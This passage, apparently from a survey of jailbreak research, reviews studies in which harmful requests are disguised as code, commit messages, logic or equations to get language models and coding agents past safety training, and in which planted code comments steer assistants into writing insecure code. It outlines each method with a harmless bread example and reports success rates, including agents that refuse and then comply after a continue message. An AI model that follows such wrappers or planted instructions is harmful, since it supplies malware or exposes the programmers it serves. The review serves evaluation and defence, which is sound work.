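Cheng and colleagues contrast Copilot's 99.4% with the 18.8% and 0% that a well-known role-play prompt achieved on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the two tests differ in both product and attack. When every system was tested with the simple wrapper, Copilot was still the most vulnerable. However, GPT-3.5 reached 68.3% and Amazon Q was less vulnerable than GPT-3.5, so being a completion tool can't fully explain Copilot's result. Copilot ran on a version of Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and differences in safety training may account for some of the gap. Amazon Q often stopped early on pornographic requests, which suggests that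 it was checking for such content.

The study has no unwrapped baseline, so it can't show how much the wrappers raised the ASR. The simple wrapper included a short, neutral opening for the answer. Without that opening, the ASR fell to 7.5% on Copilot and 5.0% on Amazon Q, mostly because the tools went back to writing ordinary code. A completion tool can therefore look safer without being better at recognising harmful requests.

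### Simple and intricate wrappers

From these results, Cheng and colleagues concluded that less advanced models may escape intricate attacks, while more advanced models may resist simple ones. The first half of this claim fits the data well, since the ASR on Copilot, Amazon Q and GPT-3.5 fell by at least half when the wrapper changed from simple to intricate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models tended to imitate the code without working out what it meant.

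A further test supports this. When the researchers hid the sensitive words of the intricate wrapper inside a long, unrelated sentence, the attack success rate fell by another 7 to 16 percentage points on the three weaker systems but by only 1.3 points on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the two-factor model, these drops would reflect a loss of comprehension.

Only GPT-4o's results support the second half of the claim. Its ASR was 4.8 points higher with the intricate wrapper than with the simple one, but the 95% margin of error for that difference is about 7 points, even if all 400 attempts were independent. GPT-4 resisted the simple wrapper better than GPT-3.5 did, but its ASR fell from 23.8% with the simple wrapper to 16.3% with the intricate one. The study therefore gives good evidence that weak models misread complicated wrappers, but little evidence that strong models are especially vulnerable to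 them.

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the tests on the two completion tools in Go, the less common language that had made Claude 2 more vulnerable in the CodeAttack experiments. With the simple wrapper, Amazon Q's ASR rose from 46.3% to 71.3%, while Copilot's stayed near 99%. With the intricate wrapper, both rose by 9 or 10 points. These results partly support Ren and colleagues' suggestion that safety training generalizes less well to rarer languages, at least in these two products.

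### Intent in the description of a software change

Programmers usually describe each change they make to a shared program in a short note called a commit message. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Qin and colleagues (2025) put the disallowed part of a request in this message. The main instruction asked the model only to produce the program as it would look after the change. For the bread request, the commit message would describe a new function that prints the steps for baking bread, and the instruction would not mention bread.

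Ouyang and colleagues reasoned that safety training teaches models to look for harmful intent in the instruction itself. They tested this on five general models and two code-specialised ones using RMCBench, a set of requests for malicious software. Some requests asked for a whole program from a description, some for the body of a named function, and others for a missing block in an otherwise complete program.

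They also separated two outcomes that many studies combine. Their ASR counts every answer in which the model tried to help, even if it wrote nothing useful. Their "malicious ratio" counts only answers whose code matches the harmful function described in the request. The table gives percentages averaged over the seven models.

| Task | Requests | Plainly stated: ASR | Plainly stated: malicious ratio | In a commit message: ASR | In a commit message: malicious ratio |
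|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 182 | 49.4 | 42.6 | 79.1 | 64.8 |
| Complete a function | 36 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
| Fill in a missing block | 64 | 96.2 | 74.8 | 98.2 | 79.2 |

The commit message had a large effect when the model was writing a program from scratch. Some of that effect may have come from the role and output rules that the new prompt also added, rather than from moving the harmful intent. The disguise hardly mattered when only a block was missing, since the models tried to help with 96% of those requests even when the harmful purpose was stated plainly.

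The original RMCBench study found a similar pattern in 11 models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code requests, reports that those models refused 40.4% of requests to write code from a description and 11.5% of requests that came with existing code. The two groups contain different requests, which may explain some of the gap. Young and Moody warn that, for this and other reasons, refusal rates from different test sets aren't comparable.

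The two code-specialised models, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, were less vulnerable to the commit-message prompt than the general models. On whole programs, their ASRs were 45.1% and 68.1%, while every general model was above 80%. The 2024 claim about stronger coding models would predict the opposite. But both are small models, and the general group included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so specialisation is only one of several differences between the groups.

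Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the two code models may have had special safety training. They noticed that these models agreed to help but then returned an empty function 97 times, compared with 16 times for the five general models combined. These answers count towards the ASR but not the malicious ratio. CodeLlama-13B had an ASR of 45.1% and a malicious ratio of 19.2%. An empty function could be a deliberate safeguard, but a small model might also return one because it can't do the task.

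To check the malicious ratio, two of the researchers reviewed 91 answers counted as successes under the ASR and found that 15 of them (about 16%) did not match the harmful purpose. The judging model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with them on 94.5% of the sample. Nobody ran the programs for this measure, so it still depends on a judgement about what the code appears to do.

### Agents that finish a harmful file

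A coding agent runs a language model in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model selects an action, receives the result and repeats this until it marks the task as finished. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as agents, mainly in the open-source framework OpenHands, and checked whether the harmful programs the models produced would run.

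The agents worked in three kinds of workspace. In an empty workspace, they received one of 182 written requests for malicious software. In a single-file workspace, they had to fill a marked gap in one of 100 partly written malicious programs. In a multi-file workspace, they had to write the one missing function in one of 180 projects.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. If the result was harmful, the researchers checked that the code parsed (had no syntax errors) and then had a separate agent run it in an isolated container. The code passed this last test if it ran to the end without an error. The table shows the percentage of all tasks that passed each stage.

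| Model and workspace | Complied | Harmful | Parsed | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single file | 98 | 88 | 41 | 7 |
| o1, single file | 60 | 53 | 21 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, single file | 97 | 84 | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, single file | 98 | 94 | 43 | 8 |
| Mistral Large, single file | 57 | 55 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, single file | 56 | 53 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average, single file** | **78** | **71** | **26** | **4** |
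| **Average, empty workspace** | **61** | **58** | **52** | **27** |
| **Average, several files** | **84** | **74** | **60** | **31** |

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B complied with 97% to 98% of the single-file tasks, whereas GPT-4.1 complied with only 33% of requests in an empty workspace. Those two sets of tasks differ in content. The multi-file projects allow a closer comparison because the researchers generated them from the same requests they used in the empty workspace. GPT-4.1 complied with 97% of these and o1 with 65%, up from 24% in the empty workspace. Saha and colleagues think the surrounding code makes the task look like ordinary code completion.

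Llama 3.1 70B, at 56%, looked safer because it lacked skill rather than because it was cautious, as did the small models that misread CodeAttack's stack. The agents had to replace a placeholder in the file, and the judge was instructed to count a file that still contained the placeholder as a refusal. About half of all single-file runs included at least one failed edit, and in about 11% the problem lasted until the end. Saha and colleagues attribute Llama's lower success to difficulty with this step. Their explanation is supported by the finding that only 4% of its outputs were both harmful and free of syntax errors.

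The results for o1 need a different explanation. It was also the most resistant model in the empty workspace, where there was no placeholder to replace, so it probably did refuse more often. Since o1 is a reasoning model and not weak at coding, its results make it hard to attribute the other three models' 97% to 98% compliance simply to coding ability.

Models also seem to have refused less when working as agents. On requests that openly named the malicious purpose, the seven models had an average ASR of 31% when queried directly and 45% as agents. In some runs, a model refused at first, received the framework's automatic message to continue, and then began an "educational" version that grew into a full program. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with an ASR of 34% when queried directly and 15% as an agent. As an agent, it often stopped to ask for clarification, but there was no user to answer.

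### Compliance and working harmful code

The share of single-file tasks that ended in a running program can be written as a product of four probabilities:

P(complies) × P(harmful, given compliance) × P(parses, given harmful) × P(runs, given parses).

Using the averages for the six models in the table, this is

0.777 × 0.916 × 0.365 × 0.167 ≈ 0.043.

Counting just the first two factors would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 71%, but only about 4% of the tasks ended with a harmful program that ran. Many of the other tasks produced code with missing components, no proper starting point or a half-finished edit.

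The ASR is also a misleading way to rank the workspaces by danger. It was higher in the single-file workspace (71%) than in the empty one (58%), but agents in the empty workspace produced running harmful programs about six times as often, probably because writing a new script was easier than repairing someone else's file. In the multi-file projects, where the other files showed how the missing function should fit in, the share that ran rose to 31%.

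The 4% from the run test estimates how often the agents produced a program that ran immediately, which is an imperfect measure of how often they produced something useful to an attacker. A program can finish without an error and still not do what its author wanted, and one that crashes in a container might work on another system or after a small fix.

None of the four stages measures how much the model contributed. If a file already contains a bread recipe and the model adds only the line that prints it, the finished program gives the recipe, but nearly all of it was there before the model started. In the single-file and multi-file tests, the judge was told to count any completion as harmful if the whole program was malicious, even if the added code was harmless by itself. The ASR shows that the agent failed to object, but it may greatly overstate how much the agent helped an attacker who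 already had most of the malware.

Whether the code runs matters only when the request is for software. In CodeAttack, the requested output was a list of steps, which a person can read even if the program around it crashes, so judging the quality of the text makes more sense than running the code.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026), which describes a collection of malicious-code requests, argues that coding models should meet a stricter refusal standard than chat assistants because complying once can have more severe consequences. That is a good reason to measure how many of the generated programs work, and to take even a low percentage seriously.

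### Copilot with the models of 2026

By 2026, Copilot included an agent that could run on models from several companies, so the 2024 results are weak evidence about its current safety. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested this version between April and June with two models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). They gave each model 204 harmful requests from three test sets and collected 816 answers in total.

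When the researchers asked directly, only 8 of the 816 answers were harmful. Presenting the requests as a single code-fixing task also produced 8, so the programming framing alone made almost no difference. When they spread the work over a longer software project, all 816 answers were harmful. Two experts checked that every one was specific, usable and responsive to the request, which is a much stricter test than checking for a refusal.

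The longer session differed from the direct request in several ways, including the number of turns and the feedback the agent received, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the failure. Because the result was 100% for every model, it also can't show whether one model was safer than another. It does show that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to what it will write in a coding session.

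### Insecure code from a planted comment

A coding assistant can also receive instructions from someone other than its user, because it reads files that the user may have copied from elsewhere. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) explains that an assistant may treat text in an imported file as a legitimate project requirement. Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection. Its victim is the programmer using the assistant, whereas in the jailbreaks described so far, the user was the attacker.

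Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, studied a form of this in which the request for insecure code appears in a comment. For example, a comment in a baking website's code might contain an instruction for the assistant to display whatever visitors type without checking it first. The page could work well for ordinary visitors while letting a malicious one attack the others.

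The researchers gave 700 small web programs with such comments and 700 ordinary Python tasks to ten open models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Four were base models and six were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). The researchers combined five automatic checks to find security weaknesses, and counted an output as vulnerable if it contained at least one of medium or higher severity.

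Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of outputs were vulnerable with the insecure comments, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. The comments can't explain the whole difference, because all the programs that contained them handled input from website visitors, where security mistakes are easy to make, while most of the ordinary tasks offered few opportunities for them. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test of the comment's effect would change nothing else in the program.

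Base models averaged 86.5% and instruction-tuned models 84.5%. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the two groups as practically equivalent if they differed by less than 10 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.5 to 9.5 points, which is just within that limit, but a moderate difference is still possible.

Three pairs of models allow a better comparison because the two models in each pair share the same pretraining. The instruction-tuned model was slightly less vulnerable in every pair, by 2.7 points for DeepSeek-Coder, 3.7 for Qwen2.5 and 8.1 for Granite 4.0. Instruction tuning evidently didn't cause these models to follow the insecure comments.

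Vulnerability did not increase with parameter count, code specialisation or release generation. The largest model, CodeLlama-13B, had a rate of 77.6%, while a general model with 3 billion parameters had the highest rate, 92.3%. Larger models did somewhat better across the ten tested, with a correlation between size and vulnerability of about −0.67, but this weakens to −0.43 without CodeLlama. The six code-specialised models averaged 83.8% and the four general ones 87.4%, but no pair of models isolates the effect of code training, and the study did not measure coding ability directly.

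These percentages aren't attack success rates for a jailbreak, because insecure code is a different outcome from an answer to a disallowed question. Young and Moody likewise distinguish tests of refusal, which measure whether a model declines to write malicious software, from tests of vulnerability, which check for security mistakes in code written for an ordinary purpose. Following an insecure comment looks like normal programming, so a model's safety training may not lead it to refuse.

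The similar rates for base and instruction-tuned models are therefore unsurprising and don't show that safety training fails against code wrappers. The models tested were also fairly small open models with little safety training. Munir and colleagues give one example from a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused a plainly worded request for an insecure feature but wrote the feature when the same request appeared as a comment in unfinished code. They present this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens.

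## Notation or rewriting: what makes a mathematical wrapper work

MathPrompt's results couldn't show whether the unfamiliar notation or the helper model's rewriting got requests past safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in May 2026. Requests that a helper model had rewritten as mathematics problems got harmful answers about half the time, while requests with only notation added got them little more often than plain English requests did. But the two groups of prompts also differed in other ways. Two attacks from 2025, LogiBreak and EquaCode, help show how much those differences mattered.

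### Six versions of the bread request

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the helper model for three encodings. One was MathPrompt's set-theory encoding, which turns the bread request into a search for a sequence of kitchen actions.

Another was formal logic, which turns the request into a theorem to prove. The bread problem might define *M*(*x*) as "*x* has been mixed", *R*(*x*) as "*x* has risen" and *L*(*x*) as "*x* is a baked loaf". It would then give three premises,

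∃*x* *M*(*x*), ∀*x* (*M*(*x*) → *R*(*x*)), ∀*x* (*R*(*x*) → *L*(*x*)),

and ask for a proof of ∃*x* *L*(*x*). The sign ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and → means "if … then". The proof takes something that has been mixed, infers that it has risen, and then infers that it is a loaf. Each step matches a stage of baking, but the logic doesn't explain how to carry out any of them. As in MathPrompt, the recipe comes from an instruction to illustrate the solution with a practical example.

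The last rewritten version used quantum mechanics, in which a system's condition is a state, written |flour⟩ or |loaf⟩, and an operator *U* describes how that state changes over time. The bread problem would ask for a process that makes

|⟨loaf|*U*|flour⟩|² → 1,

meaning that the flour almost certainly ends up as a loaf. Again, the practical example would have to say what the process is.

The other three encodings need only a short script, which leaves the words of the request in their original order.

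| Encoding | What happens to "List the steps for baking bread" |
|---|---|
| Addition equation | Each of six pieces, here single words, gets a letter from *A* to *F*, and the problem asks for *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* + *E* + *F* |
| Conditional probability | The same six pieces go into the formula for the probability of *F* given *A* to *E* |
| Symbol injection | List ∇ the steps ∑ for baking ∞ bread |

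### Rewriting raised the success rate far more

On HarmBench, the attack success rate averaged 46.3% for rewritten requests, 11.0% for requests with added notation and 10.0% for the unwrapped baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested rewritten requests on eight models, but requests with added notation on only four of them. For those four models, the averages, calculated here from the published results, are about 56%, 11% and 8%. The gap between rewriting and added notation on the same models is therefore about 45 percentage points, compared with about 35 in the overall averages.

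The same four models gave a similar result on JailbreakBench, with averages of about 64%, 9% and 6%. This helps confirm the finding, although the two test sets aren't fully independent because they share some requests.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that added notation works no better than plain English holds on average, but the average combines opposite effects on different models. All three kinds of added notation reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR on HarmBench, from 10.7% to between 0% and 3.1%. On the other three models, the addition equation raised the average ASR from about 7% to 20%. GPT-4o mini had the largest increase, from 12.6% to 30.2%.

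The addition equation may work by splitting the request, like the variable assignments that Kang and colleagues tested in 2023, in which case the plus signs would hardly matter. But the conditional probability version splits the request into the same six pieces, and its ASR averaged 7% across the four models, about the same as the baseline. Some models may have treated the formula as a calculation and never put the request back together, but the study doesn't report enough about individual answers to tell whether this happened.

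### Length, instructions and the judge

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to how deeply the helper model reworks a request. They argue that a reader can't recover the harmful intent of a rewritten request without solving the mathematics. Their own examples make this hard to accept, because they define the sets and predicates in ordinary English. Someone who skipped every symbol in the bread problem would still see "mixed", "risen" and "baked loaf" and could guess the topic, though the rewritten version has no sentence that asks for a recipe.

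They also acknowledge that the rewritten prompts differed from the others in length, complexity and format, so the results can't be attributed to the depth of rewriting alone. The target model's instructions also differed. It had to solve a problem and give a real-world example when the request was rewritten, but decode a message and respond to it when notation was added. Telling a model to decode a message could make it more likely to treat the request as suspicious, which might be why Claude refused more often.

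A fairer test would use the same instruction for every version and include one that the helper model had rewritten as long, technical prose without symbols. If that version worked as well as the set-theory version, mathematics would have little to do with the result. The study shows that adding notation isn't enough to get past safety training, but it can't show whether notation contributes anything once a helper model has rewritten the request.

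GPT-5 Nano labeled every answer a jailbreak or a refusal, and nobody checked the labels by hand. Its mistakes could affect the two groups differently, because rewritten requests tend to get a mathematical solution followed by an example, while requests with added notation get an ordinary answer or refusal.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano as the judge, with HarmBench's grading rules. Mu found that HarmBench's own evaluator was among the better of six evaluators, but that evaluator is a different model. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the whole 45-point gap, though the exact rates are less certain.

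Small differences between encodings should be treated with more caution. Zhang and colleagues repeated 56 of their tests with the whole prompt pasted in twice, which adds no information. The ASR changed by 5 points or less in 85.7% of the tests, and by 13 points at most. They present this as evidence that the attacks are robust, but it also shows how much a meaningless change to the prompt can affect a result.

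This bears on their claim that formal logic works better than set theory on newer models. Across GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and both test sets, formal logic averaged 42.1% and set theory 37.1%. If the runs are treated as independent, none of the four individual differences exceeds its 95% margin of error. On JailbreakBench, GPT-5 was slightly more vulnerable to set theory. The overall difference may not be real, so it may not need the proposed explanation that proofs hide intent more deeply than sets do.

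### Weak readers and strong refusers

The table gives the HarmBench attack success rates for all eight models, as percentages.

| Model | Plain request | Set theory | Formal logic | Quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 60.4 | 58.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 27.7 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
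| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 44.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.0 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 21.4 |

Vicuna-13B had no explicit safety training, but its rates of 21% to 45% were lower than those of most other models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because it was worse at mathematics, which fits the quantum result, where the wrapper added nothing to the baseline. *JailMeter* (2026), which tested 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models, also found that smaller models often failed to follow complicated prompts.

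GPT-5's rates were even lower, between 13% and 32%, but poor comprehension is a much less plausible reason for such a capable model. Switching from set theory to quantum mechanics cut the ASR by about half on both GPT-5 and Vicuna. Vicuna probably failed to follow the requests, whereas GPT-5 probably understood them and refused more often. Zhang and colleagues think the quantum problems revealed their purpose because the states were named with ordinary words. But the set theory and logic problems also contained revealing words, so this can't be the whole explanation.

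Llama 3 8B, a small model, answered about as many set theory and logic problems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is further evidence that reading such problems takes little mathematical ability.

The results from OpenAI's models suggest that safety measures can extend to mathematical requests. GPT-5 mini's ASR was 15% to 31%, compared with 50% to 60% for the older GPT-4o mini. The reason for the improvement isn't clear from the study. OpenAI may have trained the newer models on similar problems, or the models may be better at recognising harmful intent in any form. GPT-5 also had an input filter that blocked some requests about biology and weapons before they reached the model, so its rates don't measure the effect of training alone.

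Newer models weren't safer in every family. Gemini 3 Flash had rates of 58% to 67%, no better overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it also answered more plain requests.

GPT-5's resistance also depended on the requests. On JailbreakBench, its ASR was 25% with quantum mechanics, 48% with formal logic and 52% with set theory, compared with a baseline of 5%. GPT-5 mini's rates rose by a similar amount between the two test sets. Zhang and colleagues mention the input filter only for GPT-5, so the filter probably doesn't explain the difference between the test sets. They don't break the results down by type of request, which might have explained it. They propose recovering a request's intent in plain language before filtering it, but they didn't test this.

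### LogiBreak translates the request into logic

LogiBreak provides one of the controls missing from the 2026 comparison. In *Logic Jailbreak*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a version of the mismatched generalization account based on unfamiliar token sequences. They chose first-order logic because it can change a sentence's form while preserving its meaning.

Their method stays closer to the original sentence than the formal logic encoding of 2026, since it has no theorem to prove. The bread request might become

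∃*s* (Steps(*s*) ∧ Produces(*s*, bread)),

or "there is an *s* such that *s* is a series of steps and *s* produces bread". The full prompt puts a short phrase about academic work before the expression and an instruction to give a concrete plan after it. GPT-3.5 translated 100 requests from JailbreakBench, and bilingual volunteers corrected the translations.

Peng and colleagues tested LogiBreak on six models with three judges. When one success in five attempts was enough, its average attack success rate (ASR) was 84.3% by keyword match, 81.3% with a Llama 3 judge and 64.0% with GPT-4. With a single attempt, the GPT-4 figure fell to 41.8%. The baselines were much lower with every judge, so the wrapper had a large effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. On Llama 3 8B, the single-attempt ASR was 79%, 61% or 29%, depending on the judge.

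Peng and colleagues replaced the logical expression with the plain request, keeping the academic phrase and the final instruction. On five models, the Llama 3 judge's average fell from about 81% to 2%. Removing only the academic phrase reduced it to 70%. An instruction to be concrete therefore can't get past safety training by itself, so the example instruction is less likely to explain the whole gap in the 2026 study. Peng and colleagues didn't test the logical expression without the final instruction, so the two may still work better together.

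Translation into logic changes both the notation and the wording, so LogiBreak can't fully separate their effects either. But a fairly literal translation was enough for these models, which suggests that a helper model need not turn a request into a genuine mathematics problem.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) independently tested LogiBreak on 200 HarmBench requests. In English, LogiBreak raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 4% to 61%, but on Claude Sonnet 4 the rate was 6% with or without the wrapper. Claude usually explained why the action was dangerous, and sometimes explained how to read the logical expression, so it evidently understood the requests it refused.

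The larger model was less vulnerable in both open model families tested. The attack succeeded on 80% of requests with Qwen2.5 7B and 59.5% with the 14B version, and on 74% with Llama 3.1 8B and 66.5% with the 70B version. The Llama difference is within the margin of error for 200 requests, but it was wider on the 520 requests in AdvBench, where the attack succeeded on 77% with the 8B model and 63% with the 70B. These results count against the idea that a better grasp of logic makes a model easier to jailbreak.

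Atil and colleagues also translated the names inside the expressions, such as "Steps" and "Produces", into nine other languages without changing the logical form. GPT-4o's ASR ranged from 44% in Spanish to 65% in Arabic, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 2.5% in German to 29.5% in Swahili. Because the logical form was constant, the models must have responded to the words as well, although their comprehension and safety training may both vary by language.

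Comprehension did seem to limit LogiBreak on small models in some languages. Peng and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B often misunderstood requests written in logical notation in Chinese and Japanese, even when they didn't refuse. This finding is harder to interpret because the two judge models gave very different scores. For a single attempt in Japanese, the average attack success rate across five models was 88% according to the Llama 3 judge and 32% according to GPT-4. In Chinese, GPT-4 gave the higher figure, 71% compared with 49%.

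### EquaCode combines an equation with a program

A mathematical wrapper can also work without any rewriting by a helper model. Liang, Huang and Chen (2025), in *EquaCode*, put each request into a fixed template that joins an equation to an unfinished program. The equation is

*B* + *C* + *x* = *A*,

where *A* is the original request, *B* is the person carrying it out, *C* is the tools and *x* is the unknown steps. For the bread request, *B* could be a baker and *C* an oven and a bowl, and solving for *x* would mean writing the recipe. The plus signs don't stand for real addition. The program then stores *A*, *B* and *C* in a class and leaves a list of steps to fill, much as CodeAttack does.

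Liang and colleagues sent all 520 AdvBench requests to ten models, once each. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The average attack success rate in the published tables is 87.0%, although the paper's introduction gives a different figure. The rate was between 81% and 100% for nine models, but 17.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time.

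To test the parts separately, the researchers used 50 requests, a Llama-based judge and a slightly different group of models. They compared the equation, the program and the full template with a prompt that asked the model in ordinary language to break the task into steps. The table gives the ASRs as percentages.

| Model | Ordinary language | Equation only | Program only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
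| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76 | 74 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 42 | 66 | 94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 74 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 30 | 54 | 88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 16 | 26 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 32 | 54 | 70 |
| **Average** | **17.3** | **44.7** | **65.7** | **87.3** |

The combination beat both of its parts on five models and tied with the program alone on GPT-4 Turbo. Liang and colleagues describe the result as greater than the sum of the parts, but the parts' average rates, 44.7% and 65.7%, add up to more than the combination's 87.3%. A sum is a harsh test, since no rate can exceed 100%. The claim does hold on GPT-4o mini, where the combination reached 74% and the parts add up to 42%, and on GPT-4o, where the combination exceeded the sum by only two requests.

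GPT-3.5 was the only model on which the equation did no better than ordinary language. Liang and colleagues found that the model sometimes only rearranged the terms, as if answering the bread problem with *x* = *A* − *B* − *C*.

They also argue that better mathematics and coding skills bring greater risks if safety training doesn't keep up. The low rate on Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit a simple version of this argument, especially since the smaller Llama 3.1 70B reached 70% in the test of the separate parts. The two figures come from tests with different judges and different numbers of requests, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

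EquaCode's results weaken the case that deep rewriting is what makes a mathematical wrapper work. Its template leaves the original request readable, as the addition equation does, yet its ASR on GPT-4o mini was 81% on the full set of requests. Zhang and colleagues' rewritten requests reached 50% to 60% on the same model, though with HarmBench requests and a different judge. EquaCode's unfinished program may partly replace rewriting by giving the model a task other than answering the request. The equation alone reached only 16% on GPT-4o mini, so notation by itself was again fairly weak.

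Two of EquaCode's three researchers retested it on 50 requests and eight models in the 2026 CodeMimicry study. Liang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 78.25%, including 84% on both GPT-5 Chat and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 24% on Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 Chat rate is much higher than any Zhang and colleagues measured on GPT-5, but the two studies used different OpenAI models, requests, judges and wrappers. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model both in this retest and in Atil and colleagues' English test of LogiBreak.

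## Old wrappers on newer models, and what happens inside the model

CodeAttack and CodeChameleon became public in early 2024, so developers have had time to train newer models against them. For their CodeMimicry study, Liang and colleagues ran both attacks on eight models from 2024 and 2025. Two of the newest, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4, rarely gave harmful answers under CodeAttack but often did under CodeChameleon. The researchers also looked inside two Llama models to find out why code wrappers work.

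### CodeAttack faded but CodeChameleon did not

The retests used 50 requests from AdvBench and 70 from HarmBench, ten from each of seven categories. GPT-5 Chat graded every answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The table gives the attack success rates as rounded percentages.

| Model | CodeAttack, AdvBench | CodeAttack, HarmBench | CodeChameleon, AdvBench | CodeChameleon, HarmBench |
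|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 11 | 94 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 19 | 100 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 6 | 17 | 94 | 81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 17 | 100 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 4 | 70 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 31 | 98 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 34 | 48 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 23 | 80 | 80 |

One entry corrects the paper, which prints 0.43% for CodeAttack on Claude Sonnet 4 with HarmBench. That rate is impossible with 70 requests, and the average in the same row implies about 4.3%, or three requests.

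On AdvBench, GPT-5 Chat gave harmful answers to 3 of the 50 requests under CodeAttack and 47 under CodeChameleon. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 2 and 35, respectively. Both wrappers present a request as an unfinished program, so a model that had learned to recognise harmful requests in that format should resist both. These two models seem to resist something narrower, perhaps CodeAttack's template. The study doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on that template.

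Anthropic's models improved against CodeChameleon. Its success rate fell from 100% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4 with AdvBench, and from 96% to 57% with HarmBench. OpenAI's models did not improve. The attack succeeded equally often on GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat with AdvBench, and its success rate was 24 percentage points higher on GPT-5 Chat with HarmBench.

With 50 requests, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 70% is about 13 points either way, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The choice of requests can matter much more. On GPT-5 Chat, EquaCode's success rate was 84% with AdvBench but only 6% with HarmBench. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and its cause isn't clear from the paper's results.

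GPT-5 Chat was both the judge and one of the targets, which is another possible source of error. Liang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of four experts on 300 answers and found 90% agreement on average. But those answers came from an earlier study of a different jailbreak, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-5 Chat grades text inside a program.

A separate experiment, in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), also found Claude Sonnet 4 hard to jailbreak with code. A code template succeeded on 11% of single attempts with Claude Sonnet 4 and 77% with GPT-4o. With repeated attempts, 24% of requests got a harmful answer from Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% did from GPT-4o.

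CodeMimicry's lead over CodeChameleon and EquaCode, two older wrappers that use fixed templates, depends on repeated attempts. In this attack, by Liang and colleagues, a helper model writes the unfinished program and can revise it after each failure, with up to five attempts per request. Its average success rate on AdvBench was 96%, but its first attempts succeeded only 75.5% of the time, compared with 85% for CodeChameleon and 78% for EquaCode.

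The researchers also ran the programs that their successful attacks produced, and about 97% had valid syntax and ran. Many AdvBench requests ask for instructions, and a program that only stores a list of steps will almost always run, so this figure isn't comparable with the much lower rates in Saha and colleagues' study of coding agents.

### Tests on models from 2026

The most recent results are from *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which converted 47 published jailbreaks into programs that an AI agent could revise and combine. Before any revision, the researchers tested each jailbreak with 50 AdvBench requests on four models. The table shows the percentage success rates of the three wrappers from 2024.

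| Wrapper | Qwen3.7 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 14 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| CodeChameleon | 14 | 18 | 100 | 0 |
| MathPrompt | 44 | 14 | 64 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI, gave no harmful answers to either code wrapper. Its resistance extended beyond code, since 30 of the 47 original attacks also had a success rate of 0% on it. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered every request under CodeChameleon. It also served as the judge for all four models, so its own rates would be too high if it graded its own answers leniently. However, Ma and colleagues report that its grades agreed strongly with those of human graders on a sample.

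A low success rate can also mean that researchers rebuilt an old attack badly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced five attacks from the papers alone, then again with the original code as well, and the average success rate rose from 66.5% to 86.3%. Ma and colleagues worked from the papers and whatever code was available, then converted every attack to a common format, so some of the zeros may be due to the conversion.

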